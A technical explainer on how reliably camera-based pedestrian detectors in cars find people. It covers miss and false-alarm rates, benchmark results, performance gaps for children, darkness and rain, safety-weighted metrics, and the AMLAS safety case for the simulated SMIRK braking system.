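The final result is a crash probability of at most 0.00000022 for each tenth of a second, during which the car travels 1.11 metres. That amounts to about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The number looks tiny without its unit, so a safety requirement has to state both clearly. The true crash rate should be much lower, because the calculation assumes a stopped vehicle at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses, even scattered ones.

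Assuming that misses are independent could make the result far too optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual vehicle once, it may keep missing it. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it. The miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a dangerous sequence rises from at most 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The equivalent pedestrian might be someone in a wheelchair or carrying a large box. A requirement therefore has to limit how many people the detector misses throughout the car's approach, as well as how many images contain a miss.

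The number 14 also depends on parts of the car that the detector's developers may not control. If the tracker dropped a vehicle after three misses instead of nine, eight misses would be enough to cause a crash. By the same formula, the chance in ordinary scenes would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 34 with the same detector. The engineers responsible for the whole car must therefore set the limit and recalculate it whenever the tracker or the brakes change.

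By this reasoning, the number of images in which the detector can safely miss the pedestrian at the crossing depends heavily on the braking rate. At the study's rate of 5.6 m/s², the car has 25 metres to spare when it is 50 metres away. It could miss the pedestrian for another 1.5 seconds, or 45 images in a row, and still stop in time. With the emergency braking of 2.9 m/s² that Salay and colleagues assume for their car, it could miss only two images. A limit of one miss in five images is far stricter than necessary at the higher braking rate and about right at the lower one.

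Si and colleagues would set separate requirements for each function, because failing to detect a person is much worse than failing to detect a parking space. For pedestrians, they give priority to people ahead of the car on urban roads, where speeds are usually below 60 km/h. They would measure misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes separately at 10 to 20 metres and at 30 to 50 metres, with a minimum standard for each. A detector could then not make up for missed people by raising fewer false alarms, which the single score in the BSI example allows.

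Their estimate of how much repeated images help is less convincing. They take a detector with an average precision of 90.2%, treat that score as its chance of finding a person in one image, and require a detection in at least two of three images. The chance then rises to 97.3%, but only if misses in successive images are independent. Average precision also combines misses with false alarms, so it isn't the chance of finding a person in one image.

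Si and colleagues want future standards to give manufacturers a common benchmark for this kind of reliability. The UN rules put more weight on the safety case than on fixed pass marks, so for now each manufacturer has to propose its own limits for the detector and justify them.

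## Measuring how often a detector misses people, and whom

Engineers measure a detector's errors by running it on images in which people have marked every pedestrian. Nearly all published results are for research detectors, because carmakers keep their own detectors and test images private.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The detector's box almost never matches the labelled box exactly, so engineers need a rule for which boxes count. They measure overlap the same way as when removing duplicate boxes, by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Under the usual rule, a box counts as finding a person if the overlap is more than 0.5, and a second box around the same person counts as a false alarm. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in full.

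This rule tolerates large errors. In the earlier example, the woman 40 metres away was 40 pixels tall. A box of the right width that covers only her top 22 pixels has an overlap of 22/40, or 0.55, and counts as correct. Software that estimated her distance from the height of that box would place her 73 metres away.

Counting the matches gives two rates:

miss rate = people missed / all labelled people

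false alarms per image = false alarms / number of images

Suppose 100 images contain 250 people, and at a certain confidence threshold the detector draws 243 boxes. If 225 of them match different people, the detector has missed 25 people, and its miss rate is 10%. The other 18 boxes are false alarms, or 0.18 per image. Perhaps six are duplicates and twelve are drawn around postboxes and tree trunks.

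Another threshold would give a different pair of rates, so benchmarks usually combine several thresholds into one score, the log-average miss rate. Testers find the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates from 0.01 to 1 per image, each about 1.78 times the one before. They then average the logarithms of the nine miss rates, m₁ to m₉:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉)/9]

Here is a hypothetical detector:

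| False alarms per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The detector's score is 12.5%, and lower is better. Halving any one of the nine miss rates would lower the score to 11.6%. But a car usually acts on one threshold at a time, and the score doesn't show how many people the detector would miss at that threshold.

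### What the rates mean on the road

A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. At 0.1 false alarms per image, the detector would raise 10,800 false alarms an hour before tracking filtered any out. The benchmark score covers rates from 1,080 to 108,000 false alarms an hour.

Tracking removes false alarms that appear in only one image, but many last longer. A postbox that stays in view for four seconds can cause 120 false alarms, so 90 such objects would account for all 10,800. The tracker would confirm each object as a person, and the car would have to rely on later software to determine that it was not in the car's path.

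Misses also come in runs. The earlier figure of one in 100,000 for five misses in a row assumed that the detector misses people in 10% of images and that the misses are independent. If the correlation between one image and the next is instead 0.5, the chance of another miss after the first is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. The chance of five in a row is then 0.1 × 0.55⁴, or about 1 in 110. The correlation here is invented, but even this moderate value makes five misses in a row almost a thousand times as likely as the earlier figure.

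Correlation also makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. Caltech, an early benchmark filmed from a car in Los Angeles, has 350,000 labelled boxes but only about 2,300 different people (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016, *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*). That is about 150 boxes per person. If n boxes show each person k times, and any two boxes of the same person have a correlation of r, they give about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent boxes. If r is 0.5, Caltech's 350,000 boxes are equivalent to about 4,600 independent ones.

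Two newer benchmarks, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, avoid this repetition. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) counts every labelled person in their training images as a different individual. But engineers can't use images that show each person only once to measure how long a detector keeps missing the same person, which they need to know for a limit such as one miss in five images.

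### The benchmarks and the human score

Hasan and colleagues give these figures for the training images of the three collections:

| Benchmark | Where the images come from | Images | Labelled people | People per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | 42,782 | 13,674 | 0.3 |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | 2,975 | 19,238 | 6.5 |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | 21,795 | 201,323 | 9.2 |

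Researchers usually report scores for a "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The distance at which a person is 50 pixels tall depends on the camera. With the camera in the example above, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at 34 metres. With the CityPersons camera, the same adult is about 190 pixels tall at 22 metres, according to Feifel and colleagues, and would therefore be 50 pixels tall at roughly 84 metres. A good score on this subset is weak evidence of how well a detector would work in a car whose camera has a wider view or lower resolution.

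To find out how well people do the same task, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to mark pedestrians in the Caltech test images. The experts saw single frames in random order, so they couldn't use movement as a clue. When two experts marked the same images, about a tenth of the set, their results differed by only one box. The best detectors of 2015, when set to find about 95% of people, made ten times more errors than the experts.

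Hasan and colleagues give the human miss rate as 0.88%. Their best detector reached 2.5% in 2020, which narrowed the gap to a factor of about three. The human figure is probably slightly too low, because Zhang and colleagues later corrected the benchmark's labels and reused some of the experts' boxes. It also doesn't measure how often a driver would miss people, since a driver can see them move but has to steer at the same time.

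Correcting the labels also improved detectors' scores substantially. The original labellers had marked only some frames of each video, and software had filled in the rest by assuming that people move smoothly. People bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes were slightly off. The top detector of the time improved from 18.5% to 15.8% when the researchers tested it against the corrected labels. Another detector improved from 17.2% to 13.0% after they retrained it on better labels. Differences of one or two points between detectors therefore mean little unless the labels are very good.

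CityPersons is harder. The best detector in a list that Feifel and colleagues first published in 2022 scored 8.7%, compared with 11.0% for a leading detector from 2019. Newer detectors have probably beaten that, though a recent design doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on images from EuroCity Persons. Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector from 2018, had the lowest miss rate.

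### When the detector meets new streets

Benchmark scores usually come from detectors trained and tested on the same collection of images. The test images are new to the detector, but they come from the same camera and often the same cities as the training images. But a carmaker sells its cars in places where it may never have filmed.

Hasan and colleagues trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The table gives their log-average miss rates for the reasonable subset.

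| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |

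The first three were designed for pedestrians, and the last two for objects in general. BGCNet is the best of the five on familiar streets, but Cascade R-CNN beats it in both tests on unfamiliar ones. A carmaker that chose its detector by the usual benchmark score would have picked BGCNet, despite its worse results on unfamiliar streets.

Hasan and colleagues blame adjustments that designers make to suit a benchmark, such as fixing the shape of the boxes. In a comparison that directly supports this, they tested an early version of Faster R-CNN with and without such adjustments. The adjustments improved its score on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4%, but worsened its score from 17.6% to 21.1% when the researchers moved the same detector to Caltech.

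The training images matter even more than the detector's design. Every detector in the table did very badly after training on Caltech alone, which has few people per image and shows only one city. *CityPersons* (2017), the paper that introduced the newer collection, had already reported a similar pattern. Across six test sets, a detector trained on CityPersons had an average miss rate of 21%, compared with 30% and 38% for detectors trained on two older collections.

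More varied training images can close much of the gap. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large collection that included surveillance footage, then on EuroCity Persons. It scored 9.7% on CityPersons without training on any of its images, better than the 11.2% it scored after training on CityPersons itself. Carmakers have far more footage than any of these collections, so their detectors may lose less in a new city. They can only find out by testing on whole cities kept out of the training data.

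### Distance, obstruction, darkness and rain

An average score hides large differences between easy and hard cases. Distance makes the biggest difference on Caltech. The detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) had a log-average miss rate of 1.9% for people at least 80 pixels tall and 41.9% for those the paper classed as far away. The best earlier detector's rate for the distant group was 60.5%.

Distant people are small in the image and often blurred and low in contrast, so Zhang and colleagues checked which of these caused the misses. The detector's confidence was clearly connected with size, but not with blur or contrast. They concluded that the main difficulty is that distant people take up few pixels. A camera with more pixels or a narrower view would help more than a sharper lens, though a narrower view would leave out people at the sides.

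Obstruction is about as serious. Cascade R-CNN's score on CityPersons worsens from 11.2% for the reasonable subset to 37.1% for people with only 20 to 65% of their bodies visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors' performance dropped more when the joints of the lower body were hidden than when the head or upper body was. This matters for road safety because a parked car hides the legs first.

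The best breakdown by light and weather comes from a study of fairness between groups of pedestrians, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested eight pretrained detectors, four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, a collection from American roads. The table shows the average miss rate on adults for each set of four detectors, from the study's October 2024 revision.

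| Conditions | General detectors | Pedestrian detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8% | 29% |
| Night | 13% | 63% |
| No rain | 8% | 28% |
| Rain | 8% | 50% |

Both groups of detectors did worse in the dark, but only the specialised ones did worse in rain. Li and colleagues suggest that droplets on the camera disrupted the images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general detectors were tested on the same images. The specialised detectors may have done worse because the streets were unlike those in their training data, as in Hasan and colleagues' tests. Only 277 images were rainy, and they may show different cities from the dry ones.

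These figures are miss rates, which don't count false alarms. A general detector could have missed fewer people partly because it drew more boxes, so the table shows the effect of darkness on each group more reliably than it shows which group is better. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of snow or fog because too few images contained them.

Small disturbances in the image can also make a detector miss people. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, shows a street scene in which a detector finds a person standing directly in front of the car. After he scattered black and white dots over the image, the detector no longer found that person, who is still obvious to a human viewer. Patterns designed to deceive a detector can also suppress its detections.

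### Children

Children are harder to detect than adults in every large comparison so far, but the size of the difference varies a lot. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested 33 detectors, which missed children 1.3 times as often as adults on average, a difference of about four percentage points. The 24 best detectors all did worse on children.

This evidence is limited because the detectors were all tested on the same photographs, and only 7% of the 589 people in them, or about 41, were children. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the test compared detectors with one another, so it shows that detectors tend to miss these particular children. Forty-one are too few to say much about other children. Most of the detectors were also of an older kind, and the photographs were not taken from cars.

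Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on images containing 591 children and 19,524 adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was significant for every detector and for 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. It remained when the researchers discarded most of the adults to make the two groups closer in size.

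| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

CSP has the smallest gap in the table, but it misses nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A carmaker that chose the fairest detector by this measure would put children at greater risk. Brandão makes the same point about his best detector, which missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the runner-up. A safety requirement should therefore limit the miss rate for children directly, and treat the gap as a sign that something needs fixing.

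Size probably explains part of the difference. In the earlier distance example, a child at 30 metres looked as small as a woman at 40, so detecting the child is like detecting the woman from a third further away. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, which would show whether anything else is involved. Brandão suggests that detectors also miss children more often because children are rare in the training images and because they run, bend and sit more than adults do.

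If size were the only cause, better cameras would help and extra pictures of children would not. If rarity or posture also matters, developers need more pictures of children, which privacy rules can make hard to collect. Brandão notes that some countries may restrict photographing children in particular.

The gap was a little wider at night, when the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults. Only about 70 of the children appeared in night images, so these figures are less certain. Women and men had similar miss rates by day, but at night the detectors missed 37% of women and 33% of men. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of disability, because they could not identify it reliably from the images. The results therefore include no separate miss rate for groups such as wheelchair users, who may be the hardest for detectors to recognise.

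### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, although it has had more publicity. The first study was *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which labelled people in BDD100K as having lighter or darker skin. Its detectors' average precision was 4 to 10 points higher for people with lighter skin. The gap remained when the study allowed for time of day and how much of each person was hidden.

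The main test contained 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. The researchers calculated that the score for 100 people could be wrong by up to 17 points, which is larger than any gap they found. To confirm a gap of five points, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. The pattern also appeared in a larger set of images and across many versions of the detectors, which gave them more confidence in it than the main test alone would. But the detectors had trained on that larger set, and testing many versions on the same people doesn't increase the sample size.

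Their training images showed about 3.5 times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin, which may have caused part of the gap. Georgia Tech, where the three worked, reports they could correct the difference by giving the smaller group more weight in training. It also says they could not study the detectors or training data that carmakers use, because these are not public.

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, the revised version of a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, reports almost no difference by skin tone, with detectors missing 30.2% of people with lighter skin and 29.7% of those with darker skin. The first version had reported that detectors missed people with darker skin 7.5 percentage points more often, which seemed to confirm the earlier finding. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) brought that first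 result to a wide audience.

Both versions use the same eight detectors and the same 3,513 people, so the change probably comes from how the researchers ran the detectors or counted the misses. The gap between children and adults rose only from 19.7 to 20.1 points, so it deserves more trust than a result that disappears under such a revision.

The near-zero average also combines different results for general and specialised detectors. All four general detectors missed people with lighter skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of these gaps were significant. None of the four specialised detectors had a significant gap. At night, the average gap grew to 3.2 points, again with more misses among people with lighter skin, but it was not significant.

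The two studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, so both used the same American images. They also used different measures. Average precision falls when a detector raises false alarms and, at stricter settings, when it places boxes badly, while a miss rate counts only the people it fails to find. Both results could be right if the detectors found people with darker skin as often as people with lighter skin but placed the boxes around them less accurately.

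*ICON²* (2023) points out that most work on this subject has only observed differences between groups. An observed gap can have causes other than skin tone. If people with darker skin stood further from the camera in the test images, or on darker streets, a detector would miss more of them for that reason alone. Researchers could test the effect of skin tone by changing only the skin tone in simulated images.

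Skin may also affect newer detectors less. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that networks that process the whole image at once may respond to the whole person rather than to the few pixels of exposed skin. The tests published so far don't establish a consistent gap in either direction, but they can't rule one out in the cars on sale, because outsiders haven't tested the detectors those cars use.

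### Counting the misses that create danger

The usual miss rate treats a man on a distant bench and a woman stepping in front of the car as equal. Several newer measures give each person a weight, w, that reflects the danger of missing them:

weighted miss rate = total weight of the people missed / total weight of all people

Suppose 100 people appear in a test, ten of them in the car's path. Detector A finds all ten but misses 12 of the others. Detector B misses five of the ten and three of the others. Detector B has the lower ordinary miss rate, 8% against 12%. If each person in the path counts ten times as much as anyone else, the total weight is 190. Detector A's weighted miss rate is then 12/190, or 6%, and detector B's is 53/190, or 28%. In this example, any weight above 1.8 for people in the path would give detector A the lower weighted rate.

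Researchers choose the weights in different ways. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) bases them on how far away an object is, how close it will come to the car and how soon. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time to collision with the likely severity of injuries, which it estimates from data on real pedestrian accidents.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a stricter score. In one of its examples, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision is 100%. But it misses a cyclist whom the car might hit at a speed likely to kill, so its safety score for the scene is zero. The zero makes such a miss impossible to overlook, but a detector that missed three such cyclists would also score zero, so the score can't be used to rank the two detectors in that scene.

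All these weights depend on a forecast of where people will go. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that one measure based on time to collision assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Under that assumption, a child standing at the kerb will never be hit, so missing the child barely lowers a detector's score. Other researchers count everyone who could reach the car's path in the worst case. This includes the child, but on a busy pavement it may include nearly everyone, which makes the measure much like an ordinary miss rate.

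Feifel and colleagues give the clearest answer to whether the weights change the ranking of real detectors. They worked out that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 metres to stop, including safety margins, and counted clearly visible people within that distance as nearby. Only 348 of the 2,549 people in their CityPersons test images qualified. They also separated "ghosts", false alarms with no person close by, from duplicates and badly placed boxes, which do less harm because someone is there.

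They trained each of four networks 11 times with different random starting values. The table gives the average log-average miss rates.

| Network | Reasonable subset | Nearby people | Nearby people, counting only ghosts as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

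The same network ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other three changes. FPN-ResNet-50 is last on the usual score but second on both measures for nearby people, while MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last when only ghosts count as false alarms. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and on the last measure the uncertainty ranges for the top two networks overlap heavily. The test covers four networks on one benchmark, which is too few to tell how often rankings change.

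Feifel and colleagues then lowered the confidence threshold until each detector missed as few nearby people as it could. Of the 44 trained detectors, 37 found all 348 people, and the other seven each missed one. Lowering the threshold this far also produced many false alarms. Even the best detector by this measure, an FPN-ResNet-50, produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or about 52,000 an hour at 30 images a second.

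Even with a perfect result on 348 people, the detector's true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. This follows from a general rule: when a test of n independent cases contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The result is therefore just enough to support a detection rate of 99%, which Fraunhofer gives as an example of what safety engineers usually expect. Supporting a rate of 99.9% would require a test on about 3,000 nearby people with no misses. To claim the same rate for children, developers would need about 3,000 children close to the car, roughly five times as many as Li and colleagues found at all distances in their four sets of images.

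## Building the safety case, with one worked in full

A test in which the detector misses none of 3,000 nearby people supports a detection rate of 99.9%. It doesn't show that 99.9% is high enough for the car, or that those 3,000 people resemble the ones the car will encounter. Engineers answer such questions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

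### Claims, arguments and evidence

The author of a safety case starts with a claim about the system and splits it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. Here is a small hypothetical case for a detector used in emergency braking:

- Main claim: the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for emergency braking in daylight at up to 50 km/h.
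- Assumption: a driver is watching the road.
- Argument: the main claim follows if the detector has the right target, meets it in tests, would also meet it on real roads, and works only in daylight.
  - Claim 1: detecting a person 30 metres away leaves enough room to stop. Evidence: braking tests on wet and dry roads.
  - Claim 2: the detector finds at least 99.9% of people at that distance. Evidence: a test on 3,000 different people with no misses.
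  - Claim 3: the people in that test resemble the people the car will meet. Evidence: a comparison with traffic surveys by age, clothing and wheelchair use.
  - Claim 4: the car switches the function off and tells the driver when it gets too dark. Evidence: tests at dusk.

If all 3,000 people were adults, the evidence for claim 2 would still be correct, but claim 3 would be false and the main claim would no longer follow. A table of test results wouldn't show this gap. The assumption matters just as much, because the same detector in a driverless taxi would need a new safety case.

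Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, arguments, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. They also reuse templates from earlier cases. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a template can be dangerous if it doesn't suit the new system.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases for machine-learned components, provides a template argument for each of its six stages. It is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release, as most pedestrian detectors do.

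| Stage | Claim to support | What developers must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the car's engineers gave it, within its operating conditions | Descriptions of the car, the component and the operating conditions, and a list of the component's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model correctly express those safety requirements | The measurable requirements and the results of a review of them |
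| 3. Data | The images are good enough for training and testing | Data requirements with reasons, three separate sets of images, a log of where the images came from, and the results of checks on them |
| 4. Training | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes the team's own tests | The model, a log of design decisions, and test results on the second set of images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on images that played no part in its development | A log of the tests and their results on the third set of images |
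| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the car | Driving scenarios, results from testing the complete system in them, and a log of the errors to expect |

Each stage also ends with a written argument. In total, AMLAS calls for 34 items, including documents, templates, sets of images and the model itself. Developers can return to earlier stages when something fails. If verification shows that the detector misses people in low sun, for example, they can tighten the requirements in stage 2 and collect more images in stage 3. AMLAS doesn't set acceptable error rates, so a team could produce all 34 items for a detector whose performance targets were too low.

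### SMIRK's operating conditions and design

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built in Sweden, is the most complete public example. They published its code, images and safety case, and believe it was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. The case covers the software that recognises pedestrians, but not the radar or the brakes.

The safety case covers only very simple operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on both sides. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

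A radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a YOLO detector, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

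The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. It judged a miss to be more likely to kill but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, though only if they are paying attention.

To address these hazards, the team set six performance requirements, adapting several from the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues. The first four appear with their results in the table below. The other two require the detector to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position and to process at least ten images a second. The detector also has to work regardless of a pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. The requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

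### Eight simulated people

All the images came from a commercial driving simulator, which had eight suitable human figures: three women and three men in casual and business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it at different speeds, angles and distances. The team also simulated spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to test whether the car would brake for them.

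No pedestrian figure appeared in more than one set of images. The developers trained the detector on images of two men and a woman and tested it on another man and another woman. The final verification used the third woman, the boy and the construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran the final tests, consistent with AMLAS's independence requirement.

Keeping the human figures separate prevented the detector from passing by memorising them. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, each about 67,600 times. The team chose the mix of men, women and children to resemble that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, which is about as balanced as a set of eight figures can be.

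### The results, including the missed requirements

The table shows the results on the verification images, before and after adding the network that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 metres | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
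| Runs of five images with more than one miss, within 80 metres | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the driving tests took 52 milliseconds to process, or about 19 images a second. The system therefore met the last two requirements comfortably. The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those with nobody in them. Counting only images of people, the detector alone found 99.9% of them, and the detector with the monitor found 98.0%.

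On its own, the detector missed the false-alarm requirement. The team had chosen a confidence threshold of 0.448 to produce 0.1 false alarms per 100 images during development, when the detector had seen only cylinders as shapes. The rate doubled on the verification images, and roughly half of the false alarms were pyramids. Borg and colleagues relied on the monitor to fix this, and it rejected every shape. Nearly all the remaining false alarms were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would be right.

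The monitor caused a problem with the fourth requirement that the paper doesn't discuss. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of runs of five images, but with the monitor, the system missed more than once in 2.3% of runs. The team tested the system against a limit of 3%, without explaining the change, and reported that it passed.

### A monitor that rejects unfamiliar people

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It trains on familiar images and should therefore rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The measure of its error is:

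error = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]/n

The x values are the original pixels and the y values are the rebuilt ones. SMIRK rejects a detection if the error is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full range.

The team first gave the monitor the whole image, but a cube made too little difference to a picture of fields and sky. Cutting out the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. Even then, the monitor couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least ten metres away.

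The monitor rejects some people as well as shapes. In the verification images, it rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. According to the published counts, 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. He appeared in about 29,000 images at that range, so the monitor rejected him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit on misses, although the average rejection rate for all three human figures is only 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because they considered them the hardest group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They didn't calculate a separate miss rate for the construction worker.

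The likely explanation is his clothing, since the monitor was trained only on people in casual and business clothes. On a real road, the monitor might also reject someone in a wheelchair or under an umbrella. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently, so a single mistake can prevent the car from braking for that person. SMIRK did brake for the construction worker in all four basic driving tests that included him, which is reassuring, but four tests are a small sample.

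When SMIRK rejects a detection, the driver stays in control. A driverless car can't ignore an unfamiliar object, so it would have to slow down whenever its monitor raised an alarm. Each false alarm would then cause needless braking instead of a missed pedestrian.

### Braking in the simulator

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. They chose these from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared at least once. The car began braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It didn't brake for any of the shapes in another 13 scenarios. Repeating the tests with random changes of up to 10% in speeds, distances and other values produced no failures.

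A scenario with a pedestrian was counted as a success if the car started to brake, even if it then hit the person. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. At that speed, about 58 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's curve gives roughly a one in five risk of death. If the car had braked immediately at 8 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 3.4 metres per second. The paper notes that the car barely slowed but doesn't explain why.

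### What "safe" means for SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* claims safety only for simulated pedestrian recognition in the stated operating conditions. The team says SMIRK must never drive a real vehicle. The case leaves out night, rain, dirty lenses, groups of people, other traffic and deliberate attacks.

The simulator also makes false alarms unusually easy to avoid. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in its world unless a programmer puts it there, so the tests never include a postbox, a poster or a tree that looks like a person. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so the tests provide little evidence of how the system would perform with real radar.

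Despite these limitations, SMIRK is useful because outsiders can trace each requirement to the data and test results behind it and find errors, such as the changed limit. The case shows how much work AMLAS requires for a single pedestrian on an empty road. A case for a city street would need much more evidence for nearly every claim, and far more of it from real cameras.

### What each kind of evidence can support

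Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), examine the step from a good test result to a claim about safety. In simplified form, they write it as:

if E(s) > T, then P(G) > p

Here s is the set of test examples, E(s) is the result on them and T is the pass mark. P(G) is the probability that the detector will do what the safety case promises whenever its assumptions hold, and p is the probability required. Engineers can measure E(s), but they need an argument to infer P(G) from it. Burton and colleagues propose asking whether the examples can expose faults, whether they represent the real conditions, whether the measurement is relevant to safety, and whether the result extends to situations outside the test.

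SMIRK's image tests do fairly well on the first question, because the pyramids exposed a real weakness. They do less well on relevance, because the false-alarm count includes badly placed boxes around children, for whom the car should brake. They do worst on representing real conditions and extending to new ones. Suppose the three pedestrian figures used for verification were a random sample of all pedestrians, and the detector never missed them. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 63% of other people, because a detector with that miss rate would detect all three figures about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The number of images doesn't lower this limit, because they all show the same three figures.

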